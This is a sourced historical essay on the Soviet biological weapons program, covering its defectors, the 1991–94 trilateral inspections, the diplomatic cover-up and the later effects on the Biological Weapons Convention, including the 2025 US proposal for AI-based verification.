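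When the visitors asked about smallpox at Vector, their hosts talked about cloning the virus's DNA, denied having the virus, and then kept the visitors in a room for about an hour while telephoning for instructions. The team found no smallpox, but Davis inferred that Vector was developing it as a weapon, mainly because the test chambers were the kind such work would require.

Alibek later confirmed this from the Soviet side. He writes that Vector had a smallpox weapons project and that he had worried visitors would detect the virus. In 1990 he tried to have the country's legal smallpox stocks moved there from Moscow, which would have given Vector an innocent reason to have the virus, but the Health Ministry refused. His account and Davis's are not entirely independent, because Alibek had discussed the program with British officials before he published his memoir. Still, their agreement about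 what the cover story hid is good evidence, because Alibek prepared the story and Davis was one of the people told it.

Other inspectors reached the same conclusion about the sites. David Franz, who had commanded the US Army's biodefence institute, told Congress that Obolensk looked nothing like that institute and that he had no doubt he was seeing an offensive program. Leitenberg said at the same hearing that, as far as he knew, every American and British inspector had agreed (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat*, 2014). In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors had argued over whether particular sites were offensive or defensive.

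The inspectors had heard the accusation before they arrived, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people who hadn't. The dented door is better evidence because it didn't depend on what anyone had told them. But the inspectors could learn little from clean, half-empty buildings about how much agent the program had made or where the military kept it.

### The deputy chief

By his own account, Alibek, a Kazakh army doctor, began to turn against the program in December 1991, when he toured former US weapons sites with a Soviet delegation to look for American weapons. In a building at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, he found dust on the floor and a notebook dated 1973. He concluded that the Americans had no program, but his superior, Yuri Kalinin, told the Kremlin in a summary that the tour had proved they did. Alibek resigned in January 1992.

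He also had practical reasons to leave. After the Soviet Union dissolved, he was a foreigner in Russia. Somebody was tapping his phone. Officials at Kazakhstan's new defence ministry offered to make him a general if he would run a "medical-biological directorate", which he took to mean more weapons work, and they threatened him when he refused. A friend in the KGB told him he would never get permission to emigrate with his family.

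Alibek had kept the business card of a Pentagon official who had accompanied the American tour, and asked an acquaintance in New York to call her. When he visited the city in September, the Americans wanted him to stay and let them bring his family out later. He went back to Moscow instead and soon left with his wife and children, though he has never revealed how.

For about a year, Alibek spent most weekday mornings answering officials' questions in an office in Virginia. They asked mainly which stockpiles and factories still existed. One told him they were interested only in what he knew, not in what he thought could happen. The government also brought in William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, for a series of clandestine meetings, according to NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*. Patrick had worked on many of the same technical problems, so he could judge whether Alibek's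 recipes would work. When he heard them, he buried his head in his hands. He was less able to judge how many tons of agent the Soviet Union had made.

Two more scientists defected in 1992. Sergei Popov, a biochemist who had spent ten years at Vector and six at Obolensk, went to Britain and later to the United States. He had done some of the genetic engineering that Alibek supervised from Moscow. At Obolensk, he and his colleagues put the gene for diphtheria toxin into the plague bacterium. They also gave the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease a gene for fragments of myelin, the sheath around nerves, so that a victim's immune system would attack their own nerves. The other defector came from Pasechnik's old institute, and Leitenberg links that defection to the talks that Washington and London pressed on Moscow that September.

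### What the defectors could not know

All four defectors had worked for Biopreparat, and none came from the Defence Ministry's own institutes. This limited what they could report about the arsenal because, as Alibek explained in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, the military stored the weapons at its own sites. Pasechnik and Alibek were managers, but even they had no access to top-level decisions or war plans. Alibek describes himself as an administrator and scientist, not a strategist.

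Twenty-five years after Pasechnik defected, Davis's *The Elephant in the Room* listed questions he thought were still open, including what had happened to the war plans, the weapon strains and the cultures for starting mass production. Leitenberg replied that his and Zilinskas's research could answer many of them, and that the Defence Ministry "unquestionably" still had the cultures. He is probably right about the cultures, but he was inferring this, since no foreigner had been inside the three military institutes.

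Some of Alibek's most alarming claims go well beyond what he had seen. He writes that a senior officer casually told him that Soviet aircraft had attacked Afghan guerrillas with glanders at least once between 1982 and 1984. An American official told him there had been unexplained outbreaks among the guerrillas. But disease is common in wartime, so the reported outbreaks add little support to the officer's claim.

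Alibek also warned that Russia might be combining smallpox with Ebola. He had himself approved 100,000 rubles for a project to add genes from a brain virus to smallpox. In the 1990s he read that Vector scientists had put an Ebola gene into vaccinia, a much milder relative of smallpox, and took this as a sign that the old plan was continuing. The scientists said they were trying to develop a vaccine. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist who attended some of the debriefings, called the combined weapon "sheer fantasy". Alibek conceded that he had no way of knowing whether anyone had made it.

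Davis was more careful about what he had learned from Pasechnik. When Frontline asked him whether the Soviets had developed a "super plague" that could defeat antibiotics, he said it was very difficult to tell, but that they had either done it or come close.

### The dispute over missiles

Alibek's most disputed claim is about intercontinental missiles. He writes that in 1988 the head of the 15th Directorate called him to army headquarters to meet three colonels from the General Staff, and told him that a decision had come from "the highest levels" to arm the SS-18, a missile with ten warheads, with disease agents. Alibek calculated that one missile would need at least 400 kilograms of dry anthrax and that the available fermenters would take ten to fourteen days to produce it. At later meetings he heard New York and Chicago named among the targets. He also says that the military had adapted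 single-warhead missiles for the same purpose by the 1970s.

Davis goes further in *Nuclear Blindness*, where he states that missiles carrying several plague warheads each were available for launch before 1985. He gives no source, but his statement deserves some weight because he had seen secret intelligence that other writers had not. However, it conflicts with Alibek's account, in which the military had never considered the SS-18 for disease agents before 1988 and missiles with several warheads were still a challenge.

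Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject the claim that the Soviet Union had such weapons. According to Leitenberg, work on an SS-18 warhead began in the 1970s, stalled and was never finished. He accepts only one relevant test flight, of an older missile, the SS-11, some time between 1974 and 1979. He also says that US intelligence agencies don't believe the weapon existed, and that Alibek did not mention it in his debriefings.

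It is hard to see why Alibek would leave out a plan to attack New York, although his silence would mean less if his debriefers never asked, and he does complain that they weren't interested in strategic questions. Making such a warhead work would also have been difficult. As Davis himself points out, the germs would have to survive storage, launch and re-entry, and then reach people's lungs alive.

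Even if Alibek's memory of the meeting is accurate, it shows only that officers were planning such a weapon. He doesn't say he saw a finished warhead. The Soviet military very probably worked on the idea, but the evidence that it ever had a missile ready to launch is poor.

### How often the secret leaked

The defections give a rough idea of how long a secret like this can last. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. If the same share held across Biopreparat's 30,000 people, about 214 knew. Multiplying those 214 people by the fifteen years they kept quiet before Pasechnik left gives about 3,200 informed person-years.

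At one defection per 3,200 informed person-years, we would expect the first defection after about six years in a project with 500 informed people, and after about 64 years in one with 50. Other plausible assumptions give very different estimates.

| Assumption | Informed person-years per defector | Average wait, 500 people | Average wait, 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 people knew for 15 years | 3,200 | 6 years | 64 years |
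| The number who knew grew steadily from zero to 214 | 1,600 | 3 years | 32 years |
| Biopreparat had 50,000 staff, as Davis estimates | 5,400 | 11 years | 107 years |
| 1,500 people knew, about as many as its experts on deadly pathogens | 22,500 | 45 years | 450 years |
| 214 people knew in 1990–92, when three defected | 214 | 5 months | 4 years |

The second row matters because Biopreparat did not start with 30,000 people. The fourth allows for the many scientists who worked out the truth without clearance. The last row suggests that the rate depends heavily on whether people can leave, since it rose about fifteenfold as the Soviet Union opened up and collapsed. But the program was also shrinking by then, and its staff had new reasons to leave.

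The first estimate rests on one defection in a closed society, so the true rate could be several times higher or far lower. If every informed person had the same small chance of defecting each year, independently of the others, a first defection after 3,200 person-years would be statistically compatible with an average of one defection per 900 to 127,000 person-years, approximately. For a project with 500 informed people, that means an average wait of anywhere from under two years to about 250 years.

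The estimate also counts only defectors who reached a foreign government, and the public may not hear from them until years later. Pasechnik began talking to the British in 1989, but they did not let him speak publicly until early 1993.

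## How Washington and London confronted Moscow, 1990 to 1996

Soviet officials soon realised how much Pasechnik could reveal and began arguing about what to tell the West. Some of their memoranda survive because Vitaly Katayev collected them. He was an engineer and defence-industry official who worked for the Central Committee and advised Gorbachev, according to the Hoover Institution's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. Officials wrote the memoranda for one another, which makes them good evidence about the cover-up. But Hoffman points out that the officials were also lying to one another, so the memoranda are weaker evidence about the weapons.

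### The Defence Ministry blocks a small admission

According to a draft note of 19 December 1989, senior officials had discussed the persistent questions about the Sverdlovsk outbreak and decided to keep blaming natural causes. The note's author hinted that the military compound might be involved.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry, under Eduard Shevardnadze, made a modest attempt at openness. It sent fifteen people a draft Central Committee resolution that would have Soviet diplomats tell the West that Moscow was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident. The ministry also suggested exchanging some information about biological weapons with the United States, but it did not propose admitting to a weapons program.

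Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected on 10 January. He denied that there had been an accident and argued that an exchange would contradict Moscow's claim that it had never had biological weapons. The second argument had merit. The Soviet Union had declared that it had nothing to destroy, so even a small disclosure would have invited questions about the rest.

Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day. He blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage was removed from the resolution. Two Central Committee staff members, including Katayev, still complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry had to assure other governments that the country was complying with the treaty, but it could not safely raise the subject even in an internal draft.

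### A protest in private

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche, or formal diplomatic protest. They told Shevardnadze's first deputy, Alexander Bessmertnykh, that their governments had information about a large secret biological weapons program. (Leitenberg dates the démarche to mid-March, but the Kremlin papers support the May date.)

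Biopreparat, the accused organisation, wrote the Soviet reply with the Military-Industrial Commission. Ken Alibek, who delivered it to the Foreign Ministry, later called it a lie from beginning to end. Karpov reportedly told him that he knew what Alibek did and that nothing in the document was true.

*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) notes that the US government had already told Congress and the public every year since 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. But Washington and London kept quiet about Pasechnik and the detail he had given them.

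Washington and London had much other business with Gorbachev, and they thought he was in trouble. President Bush had not raised the subject at the Malta summit in December 1989, a few weeks after Pasechnik reached Britain. By May 1990 the Americans wanted Gorbachev to accept a united Germany inside NATO and to agree to large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. A summit history by the National Security Archive (2020) quotes Matlock's description of him as "less a man in control" than an embattled leader. Secretary of State James Baker reported that Germany "overloads his circuits right now". A public charge of cheating, supported by a defector, would have helped Gorbachev's opponents in Moscow and made it harder for Bush to win support at home for another arms treaty.

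Privacy was defensible, since Gorbachev might have found it easier to close the program without public disgrace. But it also meant that he faced few consequences for denying that the program existed. At the Washington summit, Bush signed a trade agreement that Gorbachev badly wanted, with a secret condition that Moscow suspend its blockade of Lithuania. He raised biological weapons at Camp David on 2 June. The published American and Soviet records of those talks both omit that conversation, so they don't show whether Bush set any condition on biological weapons, but any he did set had no visible effect.

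### Shevardnadze's prepared denial

The day after the démarche, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev and Shevardnadze a letter that Gorbachev had requested about the program. Zaikov's account was very selective, and he claimed that the United States was doing the same thing, but he acknowledged that the program existed.

Two days later Shevardnadze took Baker to see the monastery in Zagorsk. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed him a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Shevardnadze may not have read Zaikov's letter by then, but according to Hoffman, the Kremlin papers show that he knew about the concealment and took part in discussions of it.

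Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. On 27 and 30 July officials met in Zaikov's office to write the answer that Shevardnadze would give at a meeting in Siberia on 1 August. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, headed *Biological weapons*, both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and a denial that any current Soviet activity breached the convention, which avoided the question of past activity. In the final version the officials added that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and had ordered the authorities to ensure strict compliance, without explaining why a country that was already complying needed such orders.

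Even the denial about the present was false. The Russian government later admitted that the offensive program had continued until March 1992. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive.

The talking points also included an offer to let Americans visit any facility named in their memo and to have American scientists work there. This was a real concession and led to the first inspections, but it limited those inspections to places the Americans already knew about.

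### What Gorbachev knew, and why he kept the program

Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program. This is hard to dispute for the period after 15 May 1990, when Zaikov wrote to him about the Defence Ministry's finished agents.

The evidence for earlier years is less direct, and Hoffman is more cautious about it. But the Politburo was discussing the stockpiles by November 1986, when Gorbachev had led the party for twenty months, so he probably knew about them. It was discussing them because Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons that might bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. That prospect apparently worried the Politburo more than the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union had belonged to for eleven years and which had no inspections. The leaders wanted the biological stocks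 gone in about eighteen months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990.

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British figures, including Bush and Margaret Thatcher, pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the program. The Spectator reported that Gorbachev flatly denied the allegations at several summits, but an American official told Dybvik and other reporters in 1992 that he had "ducked" the issue.

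In those fourteen months Gorbachev was losing the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe, several republics were demanding independence, Moscow was short of food, and Boris Yeltsin was challenging him for power. He also came to rely on hard-liners who disliked his concessions. The usual explanation for his inaction is that he was too weak to act, but he had agreed to give up missiles and tanks despite the military's objections. Shevardnadze told Baker in May 1990 that "two days will not be enough to list all our concessions".

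Biological weapons were harder to negotiate away than chemical weapons because they were illegal. Two days after the démarche, the Politburo (1990) approved instructions for Baker's visit, with a covering note signed by six officials, including Zaikov, Yazov and the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov. On chemical weapons, Soviet negotiators could offer to stop production, begin destroying stocks in 1992 and tell the Americans more about where the stocks were. The short passage on biological weapons offered only an agreement on openness and confidence-building, and did not acknowledge that there was anything to destroy. A bargain on biological weapons would have had to begin with a Soviet confession, and the Americans, who had chemical weapons to trade, had no biological weapons to give up in return.

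Gorbachev could still have tried to close the program without confessing. To do that, he needed the Defence Ministry and the KGB to obey him and to report honestly on what they had done, and he had little reason to expect either. Their heads, Yazov and Kryuchkov, joined the coup against him in August 1991. His political weakness therefore better explains why he didn't close the program quietly than why he didn't negotiate an end to it.

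Because the program was secret, almost no one but its managers could tell the country's leaders about it. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. They could do so because no parliament, newspaper or rival ministry knew enough to contradict them. Foreign governments knew some of the facts by 1990, so Gorbachev was hearing about the program from Bush and Thatcher as well as from Zaikov. He could have checked Zaikov's account against theirs, but there is no sign that he did, and not knowing everything also made it easier for him to issue denials.

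### The first inspections and their price

The joint visit to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 followed months of bargaining over how long the visitors could stay, what they could record and which vaccinations they needed. The delay gave Soviet officials more time to prepare. Washington and London chose the sites because Pasechnik had known them well. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits, is the fullest account.

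At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors away from the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Vector, technical staff admitted to doing smallpox research, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that a mill for grinding agents was for salt. The visitors could not examine documents and had to argue about taking samples. They learned enough to be confident that Pasechnik had told the truth, but found no single piece of conclusive evidence.

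According to Kelly, Gorbachev's original invitation set no conditions. But when officials met in late 1990 to arrange the details, the Soviet side asked for visits to Western sites in return. Davis says that Soviet negotiators won this concession from the State Department at their first meeting, in London, and he thinks it ruined everything that followed. The Americans and British had evidence of a violation and wanted to investigate it. Once they accepted reciprocity, the Soviet Union could make accusations of its own and demand the same access to check them.

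Alibek began to turn against the Soviet program during the return visit in December 1991. Three of the four sites were military facilities from the old American weapons program, and the Soviet inspectors saw derelict filling lines and dilapidated storage bunkers. The Soviets then claimed that the United States was preserving an inactive weapons capability. Kelly regarded this as an obvious attempt to match the Western complaint about the Soviet program.

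### Yeltsin's decree

In January 1992 the Americans pressed Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, to admit to the offensive program that Gorbachev had denied. He acknowledged it in April. His decree of 11 April outlawed biological programs that violated the convention and put a presidential committee in charge of enforcing it.

The men who had run the program kept their jobs. General Valentin Yevstigneyev and Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, had reportedly advised Yeltsin to continue it. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the responsible officials, but never did. He seems to have thought a decree would be enough.

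Lack of money probably did more than the decree to shrink the civilian institutes. Vector lost an estimated 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994, and Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Kelly thought Obolensk had turned to legitimate work because of the economy, not arms control.

That summer another scientist from the Leningrad institute defected and said that illegal work was continuing. On 22 August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, sent a new démarche. Senior officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and agreed on what became known as the Trilateral Statement.

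### Two kinds of access in the Trilateral Statement

According to the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), the Russian government said that it had ended offensive research, closed its test site and dissolved the Defence Ministry department responsible for the program. It also said that it had halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30%. If both figures were accurate, research funding per remaining staff member had risen by 40%, before adjusting for inflation.

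Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recording. For military sites, it agreed only that working groups would "address" visits on a reciprocal basis. The agreement therefore put off the most important question, which was access to the Defence Ministry's institutes, where the weapons had been made and stored. Leitenberg says that Russia committed itself to opening the ministry's facilities, but the text contains no such commitment.

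American officials were optimistic in public. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said that his government was convinced of Yeltsin's sincerity. A senior official who had been in Moscow told reporters that the Russian military seemed "responsive to civilian direction", but he doubted that the Russians he had met knew everything that had happened over the previous twenty years. This doubt should have tempered the optimism, because if Russia's own negotiators did not know what the military had done, their sincerity and Yeltsin's were little evidence that the program had ended.

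The first test was an inquiry into the Leningrad institute, in what was now St Petersburg. Yeltsin had ordered it before the three governments issued their statement. A commission of senior Russian academics, with American and British observers, met in November 1992. In practice the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work, but the observers thought the inquiry was superficial and were unhappy about some of the work still going on.

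### How the inspections ended

In May 1993 the three governments agreed on rules to protect commercial secrets. The rules limited sampling and recording, and introduced "managed access", which let the hosts restrict what the visitors saw. This table lists the inspections before and after the agreement.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Leningrad institute, Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Vector |
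| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania |
| November 1992 | American and British | St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad) institute |
| Autumn 1993 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites, and Plum Island animal disease centre |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

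Kelly lists five sites, all non-military, that were visited after the September 1992 statement, and the British government's count in Hansard (1994) agrees. With the 1991 visits included and each site counted once, American and British teams saw seven sites in Russia, out of a program with 40 to 50 facilities. None of the seven belonged to the Defence Ministry. Soviet and Russian teams saw eight sites in the West, including three military ones.

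The Western teams could visit only four sites in each round, which led to arguments about what counted as one site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The Russians drew the boundary by legal ownership and let the visitors see a neighbouring building only if they gave up another site. Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams found evidence of activity since 1975 that didn't fit a civilian purpose, including large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack and space for weapons-filling lines.

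The return visits caused trouble in the United States. At Pfizer's plant in Vigo, Indiana, the Russians saw the remains of an anthrax factory from the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in, and the visits alarmed the whole American drug industry. In Liverpool, Evans Medical, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, satisfied the Russians fairly easily with help from government advisers. Valuable secrets gave even innocent companies good reason to resist an inspection that could clear them.

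The negotiators then turned to the military laboratories. The plan had been for several working groups, but a British minister, Tony Lloyd, later told Parliament that only one had met, and only twice, in London and Moscow in 1994 (Hansard). The group spent much of its time on "Rules of the Road", the conditions Russia wanted settled before anyone visited a military site. These included a two-day limit, a narrow definition of a site, and objectives that both sides had to approve in advance. The officials also had to define a military biological facility and decide whether visits should include laboratories that the three countries ran abroad.

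At the London meeting the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old weapons programs, but Russia gave none. The Russians made a presentation in Moscow that autumn, but it fell well short of what the others expected. Without a full account of the past, inspectors had no baseline for judging what they saw at a site.

Davis believes the Russians asked for access they knew the Americans would refuse, so that they could claim the West had something to hide. He calls the result "the perfect impasse". Kelly agrees that reciprocity damaged the investigation, but he thinks it kept the talks going and probably made it easier for Russian institute directors to accept foreign visitors. I put more weight on the Defence Ministry's refusal to open its institutes. Without reciprocity, the ministry would have lost a useful excuse, but nobody in Moscow was forcing it to let inspectors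 in.

Yeltsin could have tried to resolve the dispute, and President Clinton and his officials repeatedly appealed to him, but Leitenberg says Yeltsin had lost interest in it long before the talks ended. The American and British governments were also unwilling to let the matter dominate their relations with Russia, and Kelly recalls that it competed with issues they had a better chance of settling. The last exchange was in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to Secretary of State Warren Christopher, who did not answer.

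Many of the civilian institutes that inspectors had struggled to see later admitted Western donors in exchange for money they needed for peaceful work. The Defence Ministry's three main biological institutes made no such deal and were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

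## What the violation cost Russia and did to the treaty

No government ever took the Soviet violation to the UN Security Council. Moscow could have vetoed any investigation there, and Washington and London had chosen to press Moscow in private. Russia became the first state to use the treaty's complaint procedure when it accused the United States in 2022.

### Aid with a condition attached

The United States imposed no sanctions on Russia in the 1990s for the program that Yeltsin had admitted, and sent money instead. In late 1991 Congress had begun what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which paid for former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their weapons. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, with American, European and Japanese funding, gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. Western governments feared that unpaid specialists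 would sell their skills to countries such as Iran.

The aid achieved most where the local government wanted the weapons gone. Kazakhstan let the Americans pay to dismantle the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. In 2002 an American-funded team went to Vozrozhdeniye Island, the old test site in the Aral Sea, to destroy anthrax that the Soviet army had buried there. In Russia, grants brought foreign scientists into Vector and Obolensk as research partners, who could see more of the daily work than inspectors had in a few tense days. But the Defence Ministry's institutes stayed closed. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, and in 2013 it let its main threat reduction agreement with the United States lapse.

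The aid required the president to certify that a recipient was committed to complying with its arms control agreements, and through the 1990s the White House certified Russia. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to, because of its doubts about Russian chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stopped for months. But the same program also paid to dismantle Russian missiles and submarines that had been aimed at the United States. Congress soon allowed the president to waive the condition, and he used the waiver.

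A more direct penalty came in August 2020, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Defence Ministry's biological institutes at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg, which it said were associated with a Russian biological weapons program. The restrictions came 28 years after Yeltsin's admission, and the laboratories, which had stayed closed to foreigners, probably did not depend much on American suppliers.

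Penalties like these probably would not have changed the decision of 1971, even if Brezhnev had foreseen all of them. Soviet citizens, including those who died in Sverdlovsk and Aralsk, suffered the most from the program.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The treaty's members tried to add the verification it lacked. In September 1991, eight months after the first visits to Biopreparat, they asked a group of experts to study possible methods. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in January 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

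Under Tóth's text, states would have declared their biodefence programs, their high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have sent small teams on short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, though the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. A state that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation, and a council of member states, in which no single government had a veto, would have voted on the request.

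Drug and biotechnology companies worried that inspectors would take trade secrets. The Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994 had already alarmed the American industry, so the attempt to investigate the Soviet violation made it harder to build a system for detecting later violations. The US government also wanted to protect its biodefence work. Iran, China and others objected to the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western governments that coordinates export controls on dual-use equipment. They argued that treaty members should be free to trade with one another. Russia wanted the protocol to define its terms with lists of agents and threshold quantities, which could have weakened a ban that depends on the purpose for which agents are held.

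On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text even with amendments. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. In December John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without a result.

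The Soviet case gives Mahley's first argument some support. In 1991 the American and British teams knew from Pasechnik where to look but still found no single piece of conclusive evidence. Random visits on the host's terms would probably have found less.

But inspections can influence a government even if they don't catch it cheating. In 1986, the prospect of chemical weapons inspectors led the Politburo to consider destroying its biological stockpiles. It still meant to keep the factories, so a weak inspection system would probably make a violation smaller and more awkward rather than end it. Even if Mahley was right that the protocol couldn't verify the treaty, this benefit could still have been worth having.

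American biodefence work had also come to resemble the weapons work it was meant to defend against. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce an engineered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described. The government said all of this was defensive, and it may well have been, but outsiders had to take its word for that, which is also how the Soviet "closed legend" had worked.

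The Soviet violation was therefore a reason to want the protocol, but it was also part of the reason the protocol failed, because of the Trilateral visits. It was probably not the main reason for the failure. Governments knew about the Soviet biological program when they agreed on inspections for chemical weapons in 1993, so the cheating did not make them give up on verification in general. Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry, and Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the BWC may be impossible.

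### Russia withdraws its confession

Yeltsin said publicly in 1992 that the Soviet program had been offensive and had violated the convention. After Vladimir Putin became president, Zilinskas recounts, senior Russian officials began saying that it had been strictly defensive and had broken no law. This account, which became the state's official history, was the "closed legend", the cover story Biopreparat had once told its own staff.

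If the program was defensive, Russia has no weapon strains to account for, nobody to hold responsible, and no reason to give the account of its past work that it withheld in 1994.

Since 2021, annual U.S. compliance reports have stated that Russia has an active offensive biological weapons program. The U.S. State Department (2025) repeated the finding in April 2025 and judged that Russia was violating the ban in Article I and the duty to destroy stocks in Article II. The published version offers little evidence. Readers have reason to want more after the yellow rain accusations, although U.S. agencies were right about Sverdlovsk when many scientists were wrong.

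Some of the public evidence comes from satellite images of the Defence Ministry's virus institute at Sergiev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, which *The Washington Post* published in October 2024. Builders had started on about ten new buildings there after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Together the buildings covered more than 250,000 square feet, and several had features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous viruses, such as heavy ventilation equipment. Russian officials had said the site would study diseases like Ebola for defensive purposes.

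The images show that Russia is spending heavily on military virology during an expensive war. They can't show what the scientists will do inside, because a laboratory that makes vaccines against Ebola needs the same filters and airlocks as one that makes weapons from it. An honest government might build such a laboratory after a pandemic. But Russia could reduce the suspicion by admitting visitors, so its refusal to open the institute is a stronger reason for suspicion than the images are.

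Zilinskas thinks the Putin government may be preparing a new generation of biological weapons. He cites the secrecy of the military institutes and Putin's remark, before he returned to the presidency in 2012, that Russia would develop weapons using advanced technologies including "genetics". The remark is too vague to prove that such a program exists.

### The accuser of 2022

After invading Ukraine, Russia claimed to have found American biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Many of these were public health and veterinary laboratories that had received American money to make them safer, through the same threat reduction program that had dismantled Stepnogorsk. That program grew out of efforts to clean up after Soviet weapons, and Moscow was now presenting it as a weapons program.

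When the treaty's members failed to agree on the charges, Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

The result was better for the treaty than it looks, because the Council did not endorse a charge for which Russia had produced no convincing evidence. But the ten abstentions did not settle whether the charge was true. Innocent states also need verification, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have gone to the laboratories and cleared Ukraine. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the Russian charges among the events that brought governments back to discussing verification.

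The Soviet violation and its aftermath seriously damaged enforcement of the treaty by showing that a great power could break the ban for two decades, admit it, take back the admission and remain one of the treaty's depositaries. There is much less sign of damage to the norm against biological weapons. Russia accused Ukraine of making them because it expected other countries to be appalled. Russian officials deny having such weapons and have never argued that Russia is entitled to them. Iraq and South Africa also hid the programs they ran in the 1980s. No state today openly claims a right to biological weapons, and nobody seems to have cited the Soviet example as an excuse for acquiring them.

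### An AI system "that everyone can trust"

On 23 September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that his government would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to hold countries to the BWC. This surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted most talk of verification since 2001. Fluegel notes that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

The plan behind it had little detail. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a veteran observer of the treaty's meetings, Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published any explanation. According to a rumour in Geneva, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. In October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament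 committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation, but again did not describe them.

American officials finally discussed the proposal on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among its questions. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper to the negotiators meeting that month.

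Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a one-year voluntary trial in which AI would compare states' reports with public information such as budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. For example, if a laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, the system could flag it for a human analyst to review, and other governments could then ask questions under Article V.

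The obvious difficulty for a system trained on public material is the data. In 2025, 113 states submitted the annual reports that the treaty's members have agreed to exchange, but 74 of them restricted access, leaving only 39 reports public. The system would have the most data on the most open countries and might flag them most often as suspected violators.

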